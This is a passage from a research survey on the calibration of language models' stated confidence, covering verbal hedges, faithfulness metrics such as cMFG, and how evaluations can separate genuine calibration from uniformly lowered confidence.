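All four versions learned from numbers supplied in the training data, so the order should have mattered much less if a narrow range of values were the only obstacle. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's order is easier to learn because it comes from the model's own internal activity. Observed accuracy also varies for reasons that this activity does not encode, and a model can learn that part of the variation only by memorizing it question by question.

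Training can also bring the information out without a probe. In the same tests, ConfTuner used only right-or-wrong grades and reached an ECE of 0.13, with a higher AUROC than the probe-trained model (0.82 versus 0.78). Its loss also partly avoids the problem of untried values.

Neither explanation is enough alone. CalibSFT gave a model many confidence values to choose from, but without reinforcement learning the model used them poorly outside mathematics. A model that can distinguish its likely errors may still take a long time to learn to write "30%" if it almost never does so during training. The forecasting model's failure seems simpler, since its numbers are in a good order and only their scale is wrong.

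### When a weak response to difficulty is correct

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still respond weakly to difficulty if it has limited information about which questions are hard. Let *p* be the true chance that its answer to a question is right, and *c* its stated confidence. If the model is calibrated, the average of *p* among answers with confidence *c* is *c*. The covariance of confidence and true probability is then

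$$\mathrm{cov}(c,p) = E\bigl[c\,E(p \mid c)\bigr] - E[c]\,E[p] = E[c^2] - E[c]^2 = \mathrm{var}(c)$$

Regressing *c* on *p* gives a slope equal to this covariance divided by the variance of *p*:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(c)}{\mathrm{var}(p)} = 1 - \frac{E[(p-c)^2]}{\mathrm{var}(p)}$$

The slope is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the model states the true probability for every question. Regressing *p* on *c* instead gives a slope of exactly 1 for any calibrated model whose confidence varies.

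Suppose the model in the example of easy and hard questions misjudges the difficulty of a quarter of each kind. Its accuracy is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% on questions it judges easy, and 45% on those it judges hard. A calibrated model should state these two numbers as its confidence.

Its average confidence is then 67.5% on the easy questions and 52.5% on the hard ones. Confidence differs by 15 points and accuracy by 60, so the response to difficulty is 0.25. In a table by difficulty, the model appears underconfident by 22.5 points on easy questions and overconfident by 22.5 points on hard ones. A reliability diagram for the whole test would show no error. But on a test of only the hard questions, the same model really would be overconfident, because its percentages are calibrated only for the original mix.

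Comparing confidence on right and wrong answers makes the response look weaker still. Even the fully informed model, which states 90% and 30%, averages 75% on its right answers and 37.5% on its wrong ones. Individual outcomes depend on luck, so the difference can reach 100 points only if the model can predict every outcome with certainty.

Xi and colleagues' probes have this kind of limit. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, one probe had an ECE of only 0.03, but its estimates were typically about 25 points away from a question's measured accuracy. If the probe was calibrated on those questions and overall accuracy was near the 84% the trained models reached, the formula gives a slope of at most about one half. Their probes were also poor at choosing among different answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65. When a model gave the same wrong answer however the options were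 arranged, the probe still gave that answer an average confidence of 0.67.

Limited information could therefore explain part of the weak response in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The RLCR model's response was 0.25, the same as in the example, and its ECE was only 0.05 on held-out questions from the collection used for training. But after CalibSFT, the same model's accuracies and calibration errors on MATH-500 and MinervaMath imply a response of at least 0.58. This is more than double the earlier response, so the original model had learned much less than it could have.

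### Updating on evidence in a prompt

Models can also move their probabilities too little when they read new evidence, without any change to their weights. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one example, they measured how the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changes the probability that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. Under Bayes' theorem, the log-odds should change by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the sentence's probability if the speaker prefers Austen divided by its probability if the speaker prefers Shakespeare. The researchers took all of these probabilities from the model.

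If actual changes in confidence are plotted against the required changes, perfect updating gives a slope of 1. For 6,460 combinations of evidence and alternatives, every model had a lower slope. Among the ten models with published figures, slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, and larger models were mostly closer to 1. Part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency, since the slope equals the correlation between actual and required changes multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the correlation was 0.74 and the slope 0.48, so its updates were noisy and also too small, with about 65% of the required spread.

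The cause is unclear. The slope was lower when the evidence was improbable text, so the choice of sentences may be partly responsible. The study covered only pretrained models and took probabilities from their tokens, so it is not evidence that fine-tuned models understate changes in confidence. Its slope resembles λ, but it measures the response to a sentence in the prompt rather than the effect of training, which λ measures.

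Stated probabilities can also change too much. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast conversations and judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable, giving their estimates as percentages. Some models changed their estimates too little and others too much, and a user's stated opinion could push them further. Fine-tuning the models on updates that follow Bayes' theorem reduced the error.

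## How can uncertainty expressed in words be scored?

A researcher can put a stated confidence of 70% directly into a calibration formula, but has to convert "probably" into a number first. Different conversions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### From phrases to numbers

The simplest conversion is a fixed table. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, based theirs on a survey that asked people which probabilities they associate with common phrases. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, based theirs on a meta-analysis of similar studies. Four phrases appear in both tables:

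| Phrase | Chaudhry and colleagues | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 75–86% | 55–70% |
| Unlikely | 18–39% | 20–30% |
| Impossible | 0–1% | 0–10% |

The two ranges for "likely" do not overlap. Suppose a model says "likely" 100 times and is right 70 times. Scored at the midpoint of each range, the model is overconfident by about 10 points under the first table and underconfident by about 8 points under the second. A table also covers only the phrases on its list, and models write many others, such as "if memory serves".

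People can rate how much confidence a whole sentence expresses. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence. Online workers then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. The researchers identified the workers who followed instructions most reliably and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that group's average for each level. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and 1,622 sentences had at least three ratings each. The filter removes careless ratings, but it also removes ratings from people who sincerely read a hedge differently, so readers appear to agree more than they do.

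A language model can also act as the judge. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. Gemini Ultra's estimates of decisiveness broadly matched a survey of human readers. That survey covered only 18 phrases, so Tao and colleagues tested judges on their own, more varied sentences. The errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

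| Method | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with Yona and colleagues' prompt | 20 |
| GPT-5 with Yona and colleagues' prompt | 17 |
| GPT-5 with a more direct prompt | 14 |
| Small model trained on preset labels for each level | 9 |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7 |

The last model has an advantage because its training ratings passed the same filter as the test ratings. Still, an error of 17 points is larger than the calibration error of most trained models on familiar questions. Random errors partly cancel out over many answers, but a judge that consistently overestimates the confidence expressed by hedges would make every model look more overconfident than it is. The usual checks can miss this bias. Eikema and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5's decisiveness scores and their own labels for 100 answers, but the correlation would be just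 as high if every score were 15 points too high.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

Once a hedge has a number, a researcher can compare that number with how often such answers are right. This is ordinary calibration. Yona and colleagues propose a different standard, faithfulness, which compares the hedge with the model's own doubt. They estimate that doubt by asking the same question another *k* = 20 times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original claim *A*:

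$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{k}$$

The faithfulness of a response with *n* claims is one minus the average distance between decisiveness and this agreement:

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\left|\,\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\,\right|$$

In the earlier example, the model has 70% agreement on "Canberra". If it answers "I think it's Canberra", which readers take to mean 65% confidence, its faithfulness is 0.95. If it answers "It's Canberra", which has a decisiveness of 100%, its faithfulness is 0.70.

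A model can be perfectly faithful but badly calibrated. For example, a model might give the same answer every time it is asked a question, state every answer without hedging, and get 60 of 100 questions right. Its faithfulness is 1 because its unhedged wording matches the consistency of its answers, but it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

A model can also be calibrated overall without being faithful. Suppose another model always gives the same, correct answer to half of the questions. On the other half, its original answer is right 20% of the time, and only 20% of its further answers agree with it. It says "probably" in every answer, which readers take to mean 60%. Its overall accuracy is also 60%, so its signed gap and ECE are both zero. But the confidence it expresses is 40 points too low for half of the answers and 40 points too high for the rest, so its faithfulness is only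 0.60.

A hedge cannot always be both calibrated and faithful. If answers with 70% agreement are right 55% of the time, a calibrated hedge has to convey 55% and a faithful one 70%. Steyvers and colleagues trained their models to state the calibrated number.

Eikema and colleagues argue that training for faithfulness should only make a model communicate the doubt it already has, and that other training should improve what it knows. Training for faithfulness requires no answer key, and anyone who can sample the model again can check whether a single answer is faithful. A faithful model can still be confidently wrong, as they accept, so faithfulness is more useful for finding the cause of a bad hedge than for deciding whether to rely on an answer. If a model is overconfident but faithful, its repeated answers show no more doubt than it already expresses.

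### Conditional mean faithful generation

A model that states everything plainly has an average faithfulness equal to its average agreement, so it scores well if it is usually consistent. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). It sorts responses into ten bins by agreement, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then gives every bin equal weight:

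$$\mathrm{cMFG} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} f_i\right)$$

Here *B* is the number of bins that contain responses, *n* is the number of responses in a bin, and *f* is the faithfulness of a response.

For example, suppose a model gives 100 plain answers. Ninety have 95% agreement and ten have 25%, so their faithfulness scores are 0.95 and 0.25 respectively. The simple average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88. The cMFG is (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.60, which reflects the missing hedges much more strongly. If the model hedges the ten doubtful answers with a phrase that readers take to mean 35%, their faithfulness rises to 0.90 and the cMFG to 0.925.

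The usual baseline for cMFG is 0.5, the score of a model that states everything plainly and has answers in all ten bins. But this baseline is too low for a model that hedges everything. If every answer carries the same hedge, meaning 50%, the gap between decisiveness and agreement averages 25 points across the ten bins, so cMFG is 0.75. A cMFG of around 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges selectively, unless the researchers also show that its hedges vary with agreement.

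The score also depends on which bins contain answers. If agreement never falls below 50%, a model that states everything plainly scores about 0.75 too. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a revised score, cMFG*, to remove this bias when a model's agreement covers a limited range.

In the original experiments, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models expressed no doubt and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With instructions to hedge, the highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the hedges were only weakly related to agreement. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones plainly.

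Asking for hedges sometimes works better when they are judged against accuracy. Tao and colleagues found that an instruction to hedge lowered Claude Sonnet 4's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. For GPT-5, the same instruction left ECE at 0.47 and raised AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53.

### Training models to hedge

Early supervised work aimed at accuracy. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 models on their own answers with a hedge added to each. To choose the hedge, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability of the token "true" as its confidence. They corrected this confidence on held-out questions with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only rise or stay level, then looked up the matching phrase in their table. The trained models were well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, the two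 datasets used for training. The researchers left out TruthfulQA because the correction did not make the model's confidence reliable enough to use as a target.

The study used the same table to choose the training phrases and to score the results. Its test therefore shows that the models learned to use the table consistently, but not that readers understood the phrases as intended.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, developed by Eikema and colleagues, uses agreement instead of correctness. It builds training data in five steps:

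1. The model answers a question.
2. A language model splits the response into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step for their short answers, almost all of which contained a single claim.
3. The share of the model's other answers that do not contradict a claim gives its confidence.
4. The table supplies a phrase for that confidence, and another language model works it into the claim. A cheaper version adds a fixed sentence at the end, such as "It is quite likely."
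5. The hedged claims form the new response.

The researchers repeated this for ten sampled answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They kept every sample, so each answer appeared in the training data as often as the model had given it, and only the hedges were new. They then fine-tuned the model on this data to write the hedge directly.

| OLMo2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
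| cMFG, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| cMFG, prompt asking for doubt | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| cMFG after tuning | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, ordinary prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy after tuning | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

The tuned scores are only slightly above the 0.75 that a model could get by always expressing 50% confidence, but the tuned model varied its wording. On PopQA, it called 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible" and 9% "very likely" or "certain". A version that predicted a number instead of writing a phrase had the highest cMFG on PopQA, 0.81, although it never gave an estimate above 80%. This shows that a model can score well on cMFG by staying near the middle of the scale.

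The tuning also made about 10% of the PopQA answers less faithful. The largest drops were on questions that the model answered consistently, where it had learned to express doubt about some of its answers.

Using different phrases in the table changed cMFG only from 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers also gave the judge the new phrases, so this result shows that a model can learn either vocabulary, not that readers would interpret both the same way. Some of the tuned model's answers are strange to read, such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The model names a director while saying he almost certainly didn't direct the film, and it doesn't mention the other names it might have given.

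*MetaFaith* (2025) tries to improve faithfulness through prompting alone. It reports gains of up to 61%, and human raters preferred its responses to those from a basic prompt 83% of the time. Liu and colleagues compared it with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and their own method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF).

RLMF first trains a model to state a numerical confidence after each sentence. The reward depends mainly on how closely these numbers match the level of agreement among the model's answers, but it also includes terms for accuracy, calibration and format. The model also predicts how faithful its own numbers are. If a response is more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by a factor between 1 and 2. The factor is larger when the model's prediction is accurate. A separate language model then replaces the numbers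 with hedges. The table shows average cMFG* over ten datasets, after training on 2,000 PopQA questions.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The multiplier raised the score by 0.07 for Llama and by 0.32 for Qwen. The gain was larger for Qwen because training without the multiplier improved faithfulness on PopQA but reduced it on several other datasets. RLMF also made both small models more faithful than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70 with MetaFaith's prompt. But Gemini answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for the trained Qwen model.

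Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite finished answers instead of training the model. They estimate the confidence of an answer, correct the estimate using graded answers, search a list for the five hedges closest to the result, and have a language model use them to revise the text. The best initial estimates came from agreement among repeated answers. With these estimates, a correction learned on one dataset reduced the calibration error of hedges on another by 30–62%. The same three language models rated the hedges on the list and scored the rewritten answers, so these figures would not reflect any mistakes the models share about human readers.

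Yeh and colleagues represent each hedge as a distribution of the probabilities that different readers might infer, instead of a single number. They also use "faithfulness" in another sense, for how little the truth would surprise those readers. Their penalty, Faithfulness Divergence, measures how much learning the outcome would change the distribution, multiplied by how closely readers agree. When readers agree closely on an average probability *m*, the penalty is approximately

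$$\frac{m}{2(1-m)} \text{ if the answer is wrong}, \qquad \frac{1-m}{2m} \text{ if it is right}$$

This measure is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, a hedge that conveys 90% has an expected penalty of 0.50, while one that conveys 75% has an expected penalty of 0.30. The measure therefore favours too much caution on answers that are probably right. The reductions in calibration error are better evidence for the method than its gains on this measure.

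### Long answers

A long answer can mix true claims with made-up ones, so a single hedge for the whole text is of little use. Models are also hard to compare when their answers cover different facts, so the benchmark *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) specifies which facts each answer must include. For example, a prompt might ask for an introduction to a film that includes its director, release date and running time. The benchmark has about 4,000 such prompts on people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects, plus a short question for each fact.

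To find out what a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask it a short question about each fact five times and count the fact as known if at least one answer is right. They then mark each fact in the model's long answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Three of their measures are the share of known facts stated correctly, the share of unknown facts marked as uncertain, and the share of all facts that meet either condition.

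All ten models tested rarely expressed doubt where they should have, even though they were prompted to. In long answers, they stated 79–96% of known facts correctly but marked at most 6% of unknown facts as uncertain. They also often expressed doubt about facts they knew. When the four closed models expressed uncertainty, the fact was unknown to them 8–32% of the time, compared with 37–58% for the six open models.

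Training on long answers with hedges increased doubt about known and unknown facts alike:

| Model and answer length | Unknown facts marked uncertain | Known facts stated correctly | All facts handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, long, before | 1% | 82% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B, long, after | 41% | 58% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B, short, before | 2% | 89% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, short, after | 71% | 61% | 65% |
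| Mistral-7B, long, before | 2% | 79% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, long, after | 38% | 62% | 52% |

In Llama's long answers, the loss on known facts almost exactly offset the gain on unknown ones. Training only on short answers generalized poorly to long ones, where Llama marked just 13% of unknown facts as uncertain.

Some of this apparent overcaution comes from the benchmark's definition of a known fact, which is one the model gets right at least once in five tries. If a model gets a fact right only 20% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, so the benchmark will usually classify the fact as known and count a sensible hedge as an error. It also gives the same mark to all expressions of doubt, including "probably 1972" and "I have no idea".

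Faithfulness allows for degrees of doubt, and its formula averages over the claims in a response. But Eikema and colleagues' version of cMFG bins whole responses by their average agreement. A response with two claims, one at 100% agreement and the other at 20%, goes into the bin for 60%, although neither claim has that level of agreement. To show whether the model hedges the right claims, the metric would have to bin each claim by its own agreement.

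### What readers infer from a hedge

Readers disagree widely about what hedges mean. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A model that uses the word only for answers that are right 42% of the time would be perfectly calibrated by the average interpretation. But if one reader takes the word to mean 20% and another 64%, each is wrong by 22 points, and their errors cancel out in the average.

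People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues describe speakers softening statements to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, or to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Readers familiar with these habits may dismiss a model's "I think" as politeness, even if training has tied it closely to the chance of error.

Models' own hedges change with the social setting too. In the same review, six commercial models answered the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Their use of words and percentages varied considerably between roles, as did how well these matched their accuracy. When a model played a citizen speaking to a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty. A calibration score from a neutral prompt may therefore not apply to a conversation with a different tone.

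Percentages remove some of the ambiguity, and several studies in the review found that people prefer to receive numbers but to use words themselves. But a number can suggest more precision than the model has. People usually take 50% as a rough figure and 52% as an exact one.

A model can also express uncertainty by making a weaker claim instead of adding a hedge. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme sample several answers and have a language model write a statement broad enough to cover more of them. A model that is unsure which American city is the largest could say that it is a coastal city. This statement is either right or wrong, so nobody has to decide what "probably" means to score it, but it doesn't help someone who needs the name.

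The meaning of a hedge also depends on the subject. Readers infer a higher probability from the same phrase when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. If a medical model's "possible" diagnoses were right 42% of the time for both conditions, the model could score as perfectly calibrated and still leave patients thinking deafness was more likely than insomnia.

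## How should an evaluation tell calibration from blanket caution?

Suppose a model's average stated confidence falls from 90% to 60% after training, and 60% of its answers are right. The model may have learned which answers to doubt, or only to state lower numbers. To find out, researchers have to compare it with the version from before training and with deliberately uninformative models, on groups of questions chosen before anyone sees the results.

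### The same questions and the same prompt

The model should answer the same questions before and after training, and none of them should appear in the training data. If the two tests differ, a difference in difficulty can look like an effect of training. Michael and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident by 26 points on logic problems from a law school admission test and underconfident by 16 points on reading questions from the SAT. A researcher who used the logic problems before training and the reading questions afterwards would see the signed gap between confidence and accuracy fall by 42 points even if training had no effect.

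The request for confidence also has to stay the same. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, audited four models that recommended films, toys and local businesses. Each model saw a user's 30 most recent choices, recommended ten titles and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as correct if the title existed in the catalogue. For the businesses, Ravikumar also tried a prompt that tied the request more closely to the catalogue:

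| Model | Mean confidence | Titles that exist | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% → 86% | 87% → 99% | −12 → −13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% → 53% | 86% → 91% | −18 → −38 |

The same change of prompt raised one model's confidence and lowered Claude's by 14 points. Claude's drop involved no training, but it is almost as large as the half-updated model's 15-point drop in the earlier example. Ravikumar suspects that the original prompt led the models to rate how good a recommendation was instead of how likely the title was to exist. A prompt should therefore state exactly what the percentage refers to.

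Smaller changes in wording may matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two phrasings of the confidence request on 100 queries to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But scores can correlate highly even if one phrasing consistently produces higher confidence than the other. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence was more robust to rewording the request for an answer (a score of 0.99) than to rewording the request for confidence (0.91). A careful evaluation uses several wordings before and after training and reports the effect of training under each.

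### Shuffled labels

Fine-tuning on answers with confidence labels teaches a model the labels' format, range and average, as well as any link between the labels and correctness. To isolate that link, researchers can train a control model on the same questions and answers, with the same confidence labels shuffled at random among the questions.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) used shuffled labels as a control when training Gemma 3 4B. The real labels ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of ten sampled answers to a trivia question were right. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC was 0.55 before training, 0.77 after training on the real labels and 0.50 after training on the shuffled ones. The improvement therefore came from matching each label to its question.

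The result rules out blanket caution but doesn't establish calibration. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its average confidence and its accuracy were both about 50%, so the signed gap between them was close to zero, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.18 because the stated confidences were too extreme.

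Cacioli's original plan kept only training questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, so nearly all the labels were high, and AUROC fell to 0.51. Cacioli removed this filter after seeing the failure and tested only one model with one training run, so the later success needs replication.

A shuffled control can also have a good signed gap. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the calibrated labels are 90% and 30%. If a model learns to write each number half the time regardless of the question, its average confidence is 60%, the same as its accuracy. It has closed the whole gap (λ = 1), but its AUROC is 0.5. This assumes researchers sample the confidence. If they always take the model's most probable number, the control will tend to state whichever label was most common.

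### Constant confidence

The second comparison is with a constant baseline, which needs no training. Like the constant model in the earlier example, it gives every answer the same confidence, set here to the trained model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. On familiar subjects, the trained model should have a lower Brier score than this baseline.

On a new subject, the baseline's constant confidence should be the model's accuracy on familiar questions, because users won't know its accuracy on the new ones. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model was right on 62% of familiar questions, and its average ECE on six new datasets was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. Stating 62% confidence for every answer would have given an average ECE of about 0.24, so lower confidence alone could account for most of the improvement. The model's AUROC of 0.68 on the new datasets is stronger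 evidence that it learned more than to lower its confidence, since a constant scores 0.5.

ECE can't tell calibration from blanket caution when confidence barely varies, because it then tends to equal the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. This happened in ten of Ravikumar's twelve combinations of model and catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of titles that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident on films and overconfident on toys, mainly because their confidence hardly changed between the two.

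Ravikumar also tested whether confidence could filter out made-up titles. Discarding the lowest-confidence recommendations reduced the share of made-up titles by at most 1.65 points, and the share rose in 18 of 48 tests.

### Difficulty groups fixed in advance

The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, so an evaluation should report the signed gap separately by difficulty.

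Researchers can define the groups by the untrained model's success rate. Cacioli sampled ten answers per question and called a question hard if at most three were right, medium if four to seven were, and easy if eight or more were. Of 2,000 questions, 85% had either no right answers or ten, so researchers may need to screen many questions to fill the medium group.

After forming the groups, researchers should collect new answers from both the untrained and the trained model, because calculating the gaps from the answers that defined the groups can produce a pattern by chance. Suppose a model has exactly a 60% chance of being right on every question and always states 60%. It answers each question five times, and researchers call a question hard if at most two of the five answers are right. If they reuse those answers, the model's accuracy on hard questions is at most 40%, so it looks overconfident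 on them even though it is calibrated.

| Group | Share of questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy, same answers | Apparent gap (points) | Expected accuracy, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" | 32% | 60% | 34% | +26 | 60% |
| "Easy" | 68% | 60% | 72% | −12 | 60% |

The model is perfectly calibrated and all the questions are equally difficult, yet it appears overconfident on one group and underconfident on the other. Perception researchers make the same mistake when they select trials that participants rated as barely visible. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that some trials get the lowest rating only because of noise, so their visibility was higher than the rating suggests. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue that psychologists had paid too little attention to such artifacts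 when interpreting the hard-easy effect. One such artifact is that selecting questions for low accuracy automatically raises measured overconfidence.

Michael and colleagues avoid the problem by asking models to guess a person's age at death, because life tables give the true chance of success. They measured how quickly overconfidence rises as the task gets harder. On their scale, 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the best achievable chance of success, and 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six others. The models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, so these figures correspond to a response to difficulty of roughly 0.83 and 0.27. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the hard-easy effect remained in replies that showed no sign of this.

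New answers remove the selection artifact, but even a calibrated model can show the hard-easy effect if it has limited information about difficulty. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) derived the conditions for the effect mathematically and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, and researchers should read it alongside a reliability diagram for the whole test.

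### Questions the model almost always gets right

Excess doubt is easiest to detect on questions the model almost always gets right. Researchers can collect questions that the model answered correctly in, say, all of 20 attempts before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model still gets 98% of them right but states 75% confidence, it is overcautious on those questions, regardless of the average gap between its confidence and accuracy on the full test. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar gap in Michael and colleagues' study, where it got 98% of the SAT reading questions right with an average confidence of 76%.

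The model's stated confidence should be compared with its accuracy on new answers, because 20 correct answers to a question don't prove that the model will always get it right. A question with an 86% chance of success would pass this screening about one time in 20. The questions that pass are also good for detecting a model that always states 60% confidence, which would be nearly 40 points too low here.

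### New subjects and formats

A test on familiar subjects can't show whether a model has learned to judge its answers or has only learned the right level of confidence for those subjects. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 on new types of questions in 2022 and found that it remained moderately calibrated. An evaluation needs several new subjects, some easier and some harder than the training questions, with a signed gap reported for each. Steyvers and colleagues' training improved calibration in medicine and law but worsened it on common misconceptions, and an average over the three would hide the difference.

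A correlation between average confidence and accuracy across subjects is not enough to establish calibration, because it doesn't measure how much confidence changes with accuracy. On eight new datasets, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports correlations of 0.51 for RLCR alone and 0.73 when CalibSFT, an extra stage of fine-tuning, came first. The increase shows that confidence followed accuracy more consistently, but a model could have a correlation of 1 even if its confidence fell by only one point for every ten-point fall in accuracy.

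The format in which models express confidence can also change their ranking. In the same experiments, researchers trained separate RLCR models to use different formats. The version using "low", "medium" and "high" had a higher ECE than the version using percentages on familiar mathematics (0.18 versus 0.14), but a lower ECE on new subjects (0.24 versus 0.33).

Models can also keep their numerical habits when the scale changes. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual 0 to 100, but when the allowed range was 60 to 100, models gave numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers across the range. A simple check for a trained habit is to ask for the chance that the answer is wrong. If a model states an 80% chance of being right, it should state a 20% chance of being wrong. A model that has only learned to write "60%" might give that number for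 both.

### Errors in grading

Grading errors change the accuracy with which confidence is compared. If a grader reverses a fraction *e* of the grades at random, a true accuracy *a* becomes

$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With 5% of grades wrong, a perfectly calibrated model would get these results:

| Questions | Stated confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent gap (points) |
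|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always right | 99% | 94.1% | +4.9 |
| Easy | 90% | 86% | +4 |
| Hard | 30% | 32% | −2 |

The model appears slightly overconfident on easy questions and underconfident on hard ones. On the questions it almost always gets right, the errors could hide nearly 5 points of excess caution. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the errors also lower AUROC from 0.81 to 0.78.

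A grader can realistically get a few per cent of answers wrong. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade trivia answers because its grades had matched human grades 97% of the time on 336 earlier questions. Grading errors also often go mostly in one direction. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) graded the same answers from five open-weight models with a lenient rule and then required an exact match with the answer key. Measured accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, so the signed gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose by the same amount, although neither the answers nor the stated confidence had changed.

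A biased grader can even reverse whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident. Ravikumar tested several methods of checking whether a recommended title existed against 201 human judgements. For toys, a common text-matching rule that searched the whole catalogue accepted 94% of the titles, while the human accepted 49%. The models' average confidence was between 67% and 86% in every test, so they would look underconfident under the rule's grades and overconfident under the human's.

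Researchers can estimate the grader's errors from a hand-graded sample and correct for them. If the grader errs at random 5% of the time, a measured accuracy of 86% becomes (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 90%. If its error rate differs between right and wrong answers, the correction uses a separate rate for each, and it is unreliable when the sample contains few of either. Ravikumar's film sample had only three made-up titles, and the correction gave a negative share of made-up films for three of the four models.

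The correction adjusts average accuracy but leaves errors in the individual grades. Ravikumar's grader, a language model, made 24 errors in the 201 cases, wrongly rejecting 16 titles and wrongly accepting 8. These errors partly cancelled, so measured accuracy was off by only 4 points, but all 24 can distort AUROC. The hand-graded sample should include answers from before and after training, since fine-tuning can change how a model words its answers.

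### Changes in accuracy

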